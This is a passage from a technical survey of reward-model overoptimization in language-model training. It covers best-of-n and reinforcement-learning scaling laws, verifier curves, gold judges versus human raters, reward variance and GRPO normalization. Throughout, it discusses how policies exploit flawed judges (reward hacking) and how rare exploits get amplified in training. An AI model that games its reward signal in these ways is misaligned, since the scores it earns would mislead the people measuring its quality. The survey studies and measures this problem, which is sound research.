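The proxy score never falls, as selection guarantees, but the gold score jumps up and down.

### Formulas for the two curves

Gao and colleagues plot the average gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. They set the original policy's average score to zero, so R is also the gain. Two formulas fit the measured curves:

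best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial benefit of optimization, and β describes how quickly that benefit wears off. Both depend on the judge and the method.

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance, α/(2β), as the maximum score.) With the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to n ≈ 147.

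| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold-score gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 1.58 | 0.76 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The curve is very flat around its peak. Best-of-16 achieves 90 percent of the peak gain, and best-of-1,000 still achieves 95 percent. If the peak is at distance d*, the gain at distance d falls short of the peak by the fraction (1 − d/d*)². Choosing a somewhat wrong n therefore reduces true quality only slightly, though a much larger n takes much more computation.

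The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran selection with up to 60,000 answers per prompt, and the formula accurately predicted the new gold scores. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a close fit to the original data would be.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then declines more gradually than the best-of-n curve. Its gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice for best-of-n. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. The team also tried to model the proxy scores but found no satisfactory formula, so the laws predict true quality but not how far the judge will overstate it.

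### What changes the height and position of the peak

Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimization. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count, and β decreased as the model grew. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted reward models of all sizes, so their curves differed only in β.

Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to answers unlike those in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the judge might keep rewarding length after it stops helping. On this interpretation, a smaller β means the judge generalizes better to unusual answers.

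The amount of preference data also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but α and β didn't follow a clear formula as the amount of data grew.

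In a comparison of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger one started at a higher gold score and improved less. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result gives no sign that a stronger policy exploits a judge sooner.

### Selection and reinforcement learning against the same judge

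Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than selection to reach the same gold score, and more to overoptimize. Selection stays close to the original policy because it only chooses among that policy's answers, and its divergence grows roughly as log n. In PPO, each update starts from an already changed policy, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps.

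Some of that divergence may have nothing to do with the reward, because a policy can change its wording in ways that affect neither score. A small, targeted change can also alter behavior a great deal. A limit of 4 nats that works for best-of-n therefore can't be used as a limit for training.

Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning look much more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score than against KL divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it later reached a higher peak. The proxy score at the peak of a selection curve is therefore a better guide than the KL divergence to when overoptimization might begin in training, though still a rough one.

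The main PPO runs used no KL penalty. In separate runs, adding a penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The policy followed the same gold-score curve but settled earlier on it, much as it would if training were stopped early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

### How much optimization the preference data can support

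Aouad and colleagues study how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, a question the 2022 experiments left open. Their gold judge is based on Llama, and they test Qwen judges of three sizes. The policy generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and the team paired these answers into 300,000 comparisons.

Their theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to:

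√(min(log M, K))

M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge, and K is the allowed KL divergence. Stronger optimization helps when K is smaller than log M. When log M is smaller, the judge has too little information for stronger optimization to help.

The proof uses the normal model of answer quality described earlier, with standard deviation σ, and assumes that each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The limit from K is again σ√(2K), and the limit from M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and reveal nothing about the rest. Of the answers they involve, about 2pM at most are relevant to the prompt. Even someone who knew the exact quality of those answers could gain no more than the expected maximum of that many normal draws, which is at most:

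σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

To show that a judge can come close to this limit, the researchers take √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses at most M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The judge then picks the highest-ranked of the about p√(2M) answers that are relevant to the prompt. The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so for large M and K this method comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit. With noisy comparisons, ranking answers by their share of wins still works but takes more data.

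The experiment measured the highest gain over all n up to 8,192 for ten judges of the smallest size (0.6 billion parameters), each trained on a different amount of data. Four formulas with two fitted constants each explained these shares of the variation:

| Gain grows with | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The data clearly rule out a gain that grows in proportion to M or √M, but they barely separate √(log M) from log M. When rescaled to match at both ends of the tested range, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, these two functions differ by at most about 4 percent of the total rise. With noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted better for the two larger judges by statistically significant margins. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest judge. Both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns, so the practical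 conclusion is the same. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, would raise it by only 40 percent.

The law also held for soft selection, which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. However, the team did not train a policy and leaves that test to future work. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so M grew only by adding prompts. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might produce a different curve.

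Aouad and colleagues recommend choosing n so that K grows in step with log(pM). Because K is close to log n − 1, n can grow in proportion to M, so twice as many comparisons justify about twice as many samples. But the theory doesn't give a usable starting value for n. With 10,000 comparisons and p = 0.1, the upper limit stops growing at n ≈ 5,400, while the guaranteed gain stops growing at n ≈ 37. The experiment tested the height of the peak but not the n at which it occurs, so the recommendation rests on the theory.

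The theory also doesn't explain why quality falls after the peak. The judge in its proof scores each answer by its expected quality given the comparisons, so the selected answers are on average as good as their scores indicate. With this judge, more optimization can't make the selected answers worse and the gain levels off, but a trained reward model doesn't guarantee this.

The size of the rise in proxy score does not show which judge is better. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran best-of-n selection on 1,000 prompts with up to 405 answers each. They compared a standard reward model with alternatives, including their own design, which builds its score from a small set of non-negative features. All the proxy scores rose with n. The answers selected by the standard model had the highest normalized proxy scores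 but the lowest scores from the gold judge.

### Curves for verifiers and language-model judges

For mathematics, an answer key can replace the gold judge. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about 400 solutions per problem, but they normally used only 100 because that gave most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation.

They also got more from large pools by letting the verifier's highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. Accuracy was best when the top three to five of 100 solutions voted, or about the top 30 of 3,200. A wrong solution that the verifier scores too highly can win under ordinary selection, but it loses the vote if the other top solutions agree on the right answer. Voting doesn't help when many of the top solutions share the same mistake.

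*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent curves. It tested 17 verifiers on the same pools of 128 solutions per problem, all written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the accuracy of eight of the verifiers on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. A single sampled solution was correct about 81 percent of the time on GSM8K and 47 percent on MATH500.

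| Verifier | GSM8K, n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 | MATH500, n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic-Verifier-Qwen3-4B | 93.0 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 92.3 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 70.0 | 72.6 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 94.5 | 94.7 | 95.4 | 65.2 | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 90.0 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 85.5 | 85.7 | 83.9 | 53.0 | 50.4 | 51.0 |
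| GRM-Gemma-2B | 77.9 | 75.5 | 73.4 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 46.6 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 70.0 | 66.3 | 62.5 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 33.8 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 66.0 | 62.1 | 57.5 | 36.0 | 31.8 | 31.0 |

On GSM8K, nine of the 17 verifiers were less accurate at n = 128 than at n = 32, and five of them lost more than a point. None of the other eight gained a full point. Many of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance, but the declines of the two EurusPRM verifiers are large and appear on both data sets. At n = 32, the solutions these two picked were already less accurate than a single random solution, so any peak in their accuracy must have come at a smaller n, and their errors must favor wrong solutions.

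The results also show that the same judge can produce different curves on different prompts. When GRM-Gemma-2B selected among solutions from the same policy, raising n from 32 to 128 lowered the score by 4.5 points on GSM8K but raised it by a point on MATH500. A value of n that is safe on one set of prompts may be too high on another.

Better checking can keep a curve rising. The verifier in the table's first row is a version of Qwen3-4B that Zhang and colleagues trained to check solutions from the premises to the conclusion and back. It can also run Python code. On MATH500, it improved by 5.2 points between n = 32 and n = 128, whereas the ordinary Qwen3-4B stopped improving after n = 64. The extra checking takes a lot of compute, about 8,300 tokens per solution, or more than a million for a pool of 128.

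### From gold judges to people

Gao and colleagues note that an experiment with a gold judge does not measure one source of overoptimization, the difference between the preference labels and what people want. Raters may prefer an answer that only appears to do what they asked. A gold judge trained on their choices can learn the same preference, and its scores will then keep rising as the answers become more misleading.

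Gold judges also make mistakes. In the riddle example, the gold judge scored the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge. Large pools contain more unusual answers, and the gold judge may be unreliable on those. Shared mistakes are a particular concern in the 2022 experiment because its gold judge and smaller reward models all came from the GPT-3 family.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tested whether curves from simulated preferences resemble those from people. They started with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, trained reward models on preferences between its answers, and optimized against them with best-of-n, PPO and a third method that trains on selected answers. They ran this process with three sources of preferences:

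- **People:** crowdworkers supplied the training labels and judged the results.
- **A varied simulation:** 13 combinations of language models and prompts took the place of the crowdworkers, and the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels at random.
- **A single GPT-4 prompt:** one consistent judge supplied the labels and judged the results.

With people and with the varied simulation, the win rate against an older OpenAI model rose and then fell as optimization continued. With the single GPT-4 prompt, it did not fall. Agreement rates did not reveal this difference, because GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human raters about as often as another person did.

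Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels are part of the reason. A new human label differed from the majority of three others 35 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for GPT-4, and noisier labels produce a worse reward model. The comparison can't isolate this cause, because GPT-4 used the same single prompt to label the training data and to judge the final answers. A reward model trained on those labels could have learned GPT-4's biases, which would hide a decline that people would notice. Overoptimization also occurred in the 2022 experiment, whose labels contained no noise.

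In human evaluations of best-of-n alone, the starting model won 44 percent of comparisons, while best-of-16 and best-of-1,024 each won 51 percent, with standard errors of almost 2 points. Sampling 64 times as many answers therefore brought no measurable benefit. If the best-of-n formula applied to these win rates, equal gains at n = 16 and n = 1,024 would put the peak near n = 100, but the win rate there would be less than a point higher, which is too small a difference for this experiment to detect.

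Even these human judgments are an imperfect measure of quality. The crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers, and best-of-16 selection raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters, so part of the improvement may reflect length. The experiment supports using gold judges to study the general rise and fall, but not to predict the n at which human preference would peak.

### What a curve without a peak can show

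Many tests stop at 16 or 32 answers per prompt, where the curve is often still rising. The best-of-n formula shows that these results reveal little about larger pools. The next table compares five judges that all gain 10 units at n = 16 but peak at different pool sizes.

| Position of the peak | Gain at n = 16 | Gain at n = 32 | Gain at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 32 | 10 | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| n = 100 | 10 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
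| n = 1,000 | 10 | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| n = 60,000 | 10 | 11.1 | 14.1 |
| No peak | 10 | 11.7 | 17.9 |

At n = 32, the five judges are within 1.5 units of each other. At n = 1,000, one has lost more than a quarter of its gain and another has increased its gain by almost 80 percent. On 500 prompts with right-or-wrong answers, the standard error at the largest n can exceed 2 percentage points, so a test that stops at n = 32 could easily fail to distinguish these judges.

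Curves that stop at a small n can also rank judges in the wrong order for users who plan to sample more answers. Suppose judge A has α = 1 and β = 0.3, while judge B has α = 0.85 and β = 0.22. At n = 32, judge A leads with a gain of 0.83 to judge B's 0.79. The curves cross near n = 90, and at n = 1,000 judge B leads with a gain of 0.77 to judge A's 0.66.

A rising curve rules out some serious flaws in the judge. If 1 percent of a policy's answers to each prompt contain an error that the judge ranks above every correct answer, more than a quarter of pools of 32 will include at least one such answer. Accuracy at n = 32 then can't exceed 73 percent, so a measured accuracy of 90 percent would rule out an error this common. An error in one answer out of 10,000 would affect only 0.3 percent of pools and barely change the curve. These frequencies apply only to the policy that wrote the answers,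 and another policy may make the same error much more often.

Reading the selected answers can reveal errors that don't show up in the curve. A test with 500 prompts and 32 answers per prompt has 16,000 answers, so an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers will appear about 16 times. The judge will rank it first in nearly every pool that contains it. A larger improvement on other prompts may hide the resulting loss of about 3 percentage points, but someone who reads the highest-scoring wrong answers will see the same mistake repeatedly.

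## How training with a judge differs from selecting with it

Selection does not change the policy and uses only the order of the judge's scores. Reinforcement learning changes the policy after every batch of answers, and in most versions the size of the scores matters too. A selection curve can therefore miss a flaw in the judge that will show up in training, and it can overstate or understate how well the judge works for training.

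### How far training moves the policy

The KL formula for best-of-n also works backwards: it gives the n that would move the answers as far as a training run did. For large n the formula is close to log n − 1, so a policy at a KL divergence of K nats corresponds to:

n ≈ e^(K + 1)

By this conversion, 5 nats correspond to about 400 samples, 10 nats to about 60,000 and 20 nats to 1.3 billion. Each extra nat multiplies n by 2.7, so a stored pool of samples can cover only the early part of a long training run.

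Frick and colleagues write that they chose pools of 32 answers partly because such pools shift the distribution about as much as PPO does. Best-of-32 has a divergence of 2.5 nats, but they give no figure for PPO. They cite Gao and colleagues, whose PPO runs diverged far more than selection did.

More recent runs suggest that 2.5 nats is plausible for some training runs and much too low for others. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared a 32-billion-parameter model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems. On competition mathematics, the probabilities for the next token barely changed at more than 98 percent of positions in one version and more than 83 percent in the other, which had no KL penalty. A whole answer's divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens. If an answer has 1,000 tokens and each changed position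 contributes 0.1 nats, the first version would be about 2 nats from the original model and the second about 17, which best-of-n would need about 66 million samples to reach. Answers of several thousand tokens would raise both figures in proportion.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) gives a much larger estimate. It compared 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models and found a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte, or about 139 nats over 500 characters. The pairs cover all kinds of fine-tuning, and the Qwen team found that supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did, so the median probably overstates the effect of reinforcement learning.

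A KL penalty does not guarantee that the policy stays close to its starting point either. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run that periodically replaces the reference policy with a newer one, so the penalty limits the divergence within each stage but not the total. Gao and colleagues suggest that the square root of the divergence adds up across stages. If so, four stages of 2.5 nats each would end 40 nats from the start. The divergence also depends on training settings. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) plots it for three versions of one training method. It stayed near zero in two of them and climbed steadily in the third until the policy collapsed into extremely short answers.

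A selection test that stops at n = 32 will therefore often stop too early and make a judge look safer than it is. Taking the conversion literally creates the opposite error, because part of the divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't affect the reward. A policy at 10 nats has usually not optimized the judge's score as hard as best-of-60,000 would, so the converted n is best read as a rough upper limit.

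### Rare answers that training can make common

If the policy gives an answer with probability p, the chance that a pool of n contains it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.0001 and n = 16, this is 0.16 percent. A test with 500 prompts has 8,000 answers, so there is a 45 percent chance that none of them is of this kind. If one appears and the judge wrongly picks it, measured accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points.

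Training draws more samples than selection does, and it also changes the model based on their rewards. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training models for operations research, describes short runs of 200 updates with 256 answers each. Over those 51,200 answers, a behavior with p = 0.0001 would appear about five times if its probability never changed. But each time the behavior earns a high reward, training makes it more likely, so later batches contain more of it.

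Best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, so with n = 16 a probability of 0.0001 can rise to at most 0.0016. Training with a KL penalty of strength β has a much higher limit, because the ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, before rescaling. With β = 0.1, an answer that scores one point more than all the others has its odds multiplied by about 22,000, which raises its probability from 0.0001 to about 69 percent.

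A real run may stop long before it reaches that ideal policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyze the speed of training in a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable weight for every answer. They prove that if one good answer has a clear lead in reward, the time needed to make it common is at most proportional to 1/p, where p is its starting probability. This is because a rare answer's probability at first grows at a rate roughly proportional to its own square, so going from 0.0001 to 0.0002 takes about 100 times as long as going from 0.01 to 0.02. Language models can learn faster than this because they share weights across prompts. A habit that earns rewards on one prompt, such as ending with a confident summary, can become more common on others.

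An answer can also be extremely rare without containing any unlikely word. Suppose it depends on 20 choices between two equally likely tokens. Its probability is about one in a million, but training can make it nearly certain by shifting each choice, for a total KL divergence of about 13.9 nats from the original model. *Sparse but Critical* reports changes of this general type. At the positions that changed most, reinforcement learning mainly moved probability among tokens that were already candidates. Inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the original model's answers recovered the gains in accuracy.

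A small pool of answers can make a judge look safer than it is if no exploit appears, or weaker than it is if the policy rarely produces the excellent answers that the judge would have recognized. Whether the exploits that do appear in a pool predict the ones that training amplifies is an empirical question, which belongs with the evidence on reward hacking.

### When a perfect judge teaches slowly

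A judge that ranks every answer correctly matches oracle selection, even if its scores are close together. Razin and colleagues prove that training a model with the same judge can be very slow when the scores are that close.

In their simplified policy, and leaving out the KL penalty, each training step changes an answer's weight in proportion to:

π(y|x) × (r(x, y) − average reward for the prompt)

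Suppose a judge ranks four equally likely answers correctly but scores them 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 and 0.504. No score differs from the average by more than 0.0015, so training hardly changes the policy. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers sampled from the policy for the same prompt.

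The proof shows that low variance also limits how fast the training steps can grow. Without this limit, training could start with small steps and still speed up quickly. The time needed to raise average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The result applies to ordinary language models, and it covers gains in true quality as well as in the proxy score.

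A second theorem compares two judges in the simplified policy. The first ranks every pair of answers correctly but gives them all nearly the same score. The second gives one good answer a large lead and ranks almost all the remaining pairs backwards. Training with the second judge can be faster than training with the first by any factor, because it only has to make that one answer common. Best-of-n selection with the second judge would return the good answer whenever the pool contained it, and otherwise the worst answer in the pool.

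To test this, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with seven judges. The first was the gold judge, a reward model called ArmoRM. They trained five more on its preferences, varying the share of prompts for which the training answers came from the policy itself. They made the seventh by multiplying the gold judge's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which doesn't change how it ranks the answers to any prompt. They also put all seven judges' scores on a common overall scale.

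| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the data set's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold judge | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold judge, scores shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

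The last two judges would make identical choices in any selection test, but in training, the judge with shrunken scores raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate judges did. During roughly the first pass through the prompts, one of the trained reward models did better than the gold judge. After half a pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

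Shrinking the scores on half the prompts is an artificial handicap because it almost removes those prompts from training. The result for the unmodified gold judge is stronger evidence. But seven judges is a small sample, and the pattern was weaker elsewhere. The correlation with variance was 0.41 with a 1-billion-parameter policy and 0.26 in another experiment, where most of the judges had similar variances. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With the trained reward models, true quality leveled off sooner and could start to fall.

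The variance depends on which answers the policy gives, so a judge can suit one policy but not another. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models. The next table shows the gain in the gold judge's score for three of them, along with each reward model's score on the older benchmark RewardBench.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
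|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Each policy improved most with a different reward model, although the top two for Pythia-1B are too close to rank. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance with all three policies and produced the largest rise in proxy score. But it never produced the largest rise in true quality, because it was the least accurate of the four reward models on the policies' own answers.

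At least for short training runs, a selection test therefore overrates an accurate judge whose scores barely vary and underrates a less accurate judge whose scores vary more. Correcting for this takes almost no extra work, because the stored pool already contains the scores needed to calculate the reward variance.

### Dividing by the spread of each group

Razin and colleagues tried a simple remedy, multiplying the judge's scores by a large number, and saw the same trends in preliminary experiments. They point out that scaling the rewards also amplifies the noise in the training steps. Gao and colleagues note that Adam, the optimizer they used, adjusts its step size automatically when all rewards grow by the same factor, which is another reason to expect little change.

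Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with language models, rescales each prompt separately. The policy writes a group of answers to the prompt, and each answer's reward becomes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation turns rewards of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 into advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same as for rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying a prompt's scores by 0.001 therefore doesn't change the advantages, so the division would cancel the handicap that Razin and colleagues built into their seventh judge. They tested that judge only with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

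*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, only the sign of the difference between the rewards affects training, so training uses the judge exactly as best-of-2 selection does. In larger groups, the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter. Rewards of 0, 0.1 and 1 push the policy toward the top answer and away from the other two, while rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1 favor the top two almost equally.

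The rescaling can amplify noise in the judge's scores. Suppose two equally good answers score 0.50 and 0.51 by chance. Selection picks the second, which does no harm. GRPO rescales the difference to the same size as the gap between a right answer and a wrong one, so it makes a full-sized update in a random direction. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards.

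Leaving out the division helped in two experiments with noisy or graded scores. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), omitting it improved both the quality and the variety of answers when a reward model supplied the scores, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster improvement and higher peak rewards without it when a 30-billion-parameter language model judged open-ended answers. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division, arguing that it acts as an adaptive step size. The *SLAI T-Rex-V2* runs left it out, so closely spaced scores can still slow learning in current practice.

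No rescaling helps if every answer in a group has the same reward. Each reward then equals the average, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula is undefined. Standard implementations set all the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so the judge has no influence on the update for that prompt. If a pass-or-fail judge passes a share q of the policy's answers, the chance that a group of G answers ties is:

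q^G + (1 − q)^G

In a group of eight, the chance that all the answers pass or all fail is less than 1 percent if half of answers pass, 43 percent if nine in ten pass and 92 percent if 99 in 100 pass. The last two figures also apply if only one in ten or one in 100 passes. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a prompt with no correct sample gives no gradient under several common algorithms. Only a KL penalty, if there is one, still affects training on that prompt. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed this on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had answered all right or all wrong in 512 attempts.

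Ties are also common when prompted language models grade on a coarse scale. In Landesberg's main study, GPT-5 gave equal scores to about two thirds of pairs, so a model trained with groups of two would learn nothing from about two thirds of its prompts. In larger groups, all the answers tie less often, and a tie for first place harms training less than selection. If three of eight answers share the top score, selection must pick one of them at random, while training makes all three more likely relative to the other five.

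*SLAI T-Rex-V2* describes three ways to handle tied groups. The first samples fewer answers to prompts that the policy solves every time and more answers to other prompts. The second replaces one failed answer with a verified solution when the whole group fails. The third compares failed answers with a fixed value of 0.1 instead of the group's average, so that training makes each of them less likely. None of these makes the judge's scores more informative, so anyone using a selection test to predict training should also report the share of groups in which all scores tie, at the group size that training will use.

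### Judging answers from a changed policy

Selection only picks among answers that the original policy wrote, however large the pool. During training, the judge's rewards change the policy, and the judge then has to score the changed policy's answers. If the judge makes more errors on these new answers, the selection test will overestimate how well the judge works in training.

A judge's reliability can depend on whose answers it scores. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on the data set's answers judged 76.2 percent of pairs from that source correctly, but only 58.7 percent of pairs from the policy. The one trained only on the policy's answers judged 66.0 percent of the policy's pairs correctly and 63.0 percent of the data set's. These figures compare sources at a single point in time, but training creates a similar gap whenever it moves the policy away from the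 answers the judge learned from.

Repeating the selection test on later checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) would measure this directly. The experimenter samples a new pool from each checkpoint and compares the judge's recovery and within-prompt correlation with the original values. The new pools can also reveal exploits that were too rare to show up reliably in the original test. If training makes an exploit 100 times more common, from one answer in 10,000 to one in 100, it will appear in about 15 percent of pools of 16, or about 74 of 500 prompts. The original test would probably have shown one case or none.

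The selection gain alone isn't enough to assess the judge at this stage. If training has made the policy use the same exploit in every answer, the pool contains no better alternative, and selecting with even a perfect judge would gain nothing. If the answers have become more alike, the gain will also shrink, even if the judge hasn't changed. The true quality of a random answer, the point at n = 1, helps distinguish these cases. If it falls between checkpoints while the judge's average score rises, overoptimization has already begun.

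These repeated tests use up much of the compute and labeling that the method saves. A test with 500 prompts and 32 answers each needs 16,000 new answers per checkpoint, all of which the judge must score. Three checkpoints need almost as many answers as an entire *SLAI T-Rex-V2* run. Measuring the gain at one value of n with human raters takes another 1,000 labels per checkpoint. The test also requires training a policy first, so it becomes a way to monitor a run rather than to choose a judge beforehand.

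GRPO can reduce the work of a selection test because it already produces small pools of scored answers. With 32 prompts per update and eight answers to each, ten updates produce 320 pools, enough for a rough selection curve up to n = 8. The experimenter only has to add labels for true quality, and labeling the selected answer and one random answer from each pool takes 640 labels. The policy changes slightly over those ten updates, so the result is an average over several similar policies.

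Developers can also update the judge. Gao and colleagues consider training in k rounds, each with a new reward model fitted to fresh preferences. Using their formula for reinforcement learning, they calculate that k rounds raise the final gold score by:

β d log k

Here d is the square root of the total KL divergence, and β is the coefficient from that formula, not the strength of a KL penalty. Four rounds would add 1.39βd. The researchers did not test this calculation, which assumes that every new reward model has the same coefficients as the first and that the distances covered in each round add up. Updating the judge also means that a selection test of the first version describes a judge no longer in use.

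### Training on selected answers

A selection test should best predict the results of training methods that themselves use selection. In rejection sampling, the policy writes n answers to each prompt, the judge picks one, and the policy then learns to imitate the picks by ordinary supervised training. The selection curve at that n gives the average quality of the training examples. A policy that imitated them perfectly would match that average with a single sample per prompt.

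Distilling best-of-n makes this goal explicit, in that one sample from the trained policy should have the same distribution as the best of n samples from the original. Users then get the benefit of selection without generating n answers each time. Both methods use only the order of the judge's scores, so a narrow spread does no harm. If all the scores in a pool tie, the pool contributes a random answer from the policy, and training on such answers doesn't change the policy on average.

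The main source of error in the prediction is that the policy imitates the selected answers imperfectly. It may copy their style more easily than their correctness, or do well on the training prompts and worse on new ones. These errors will usually leave the trained policy below the selection curve.

Repeating the procedure has the same effect as selecting with a much larger n. If a policy has perfectly learned to give best-of-16 answers, the best of 16 samples from it is equivalent to the best of 256 from the original policy. After four such rounds with the same judge, a single answer is equivalent to the best of 65,536 original samples, and the policy's KL divergence from the original is about 10 nats. A curve measured on the original policy up to n = 256 covers only the first two rounds. Testing the judge again before each round covers the later ones, and it needs no extra answers because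 every round begins by sampling and scoring a new pool.

Training on preference pairs chosen by the judge is one step further from selection. Frick and colleagues trained their policies with DPO on pairs whose preferred answer was the judge's top choice among 16, so the selection curve at n = 16 gives the quality of those preferred answers. But the trained policy can move past the best-of-16 distribution if β is low or training is long, because DPO doesn't simply imitate the preferred answers. The dispreferred answer came from a random rank, so errors low in the judge's ranking also affect the training data, although they hardly affect selection at large n.

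In a single round of any of these methods, all the judging is done before the policy changes, so the policy can't find a new exploit partway through training and be rewarded for it. Developers also have all the selected answers before training starts (8,000 in the experiment by Frick and colleagues) and can check a sample for mistakes that the judge repeatedly selects.

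## Studies that compare judge tests with the policies trained on those judges

Researchers can measure a judge by its accuracy on labeled answers, by the quality of the answers it selects, or by the quality of a policy trained on its scores. Most studies start with accuracy, because measuring it takes the fewest resources, and test whether it predicts selection or training results. Few test whether selection results predict training results, although anyone who uses best-of-n to screen judges for training assumes they do.

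### From accuracy to selection

Malik and colleagues ran the largest comparison of reward models' accuracy with the quality of the answers they select. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. The average quality of a reward model's picks correlated at 0.87 with its score on RewardBench 2, so the scores accounted for about three quarters of the variation in quality between reward models.

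The benchmark's factuality questions had the highest correlation with selection, and its mathematics questions predicted selection well on mathematics and programming tasks. Questions with many right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, were a weaker predictor. Part of the score on these questions depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones, but the size of such gaps doesn't affect selection.

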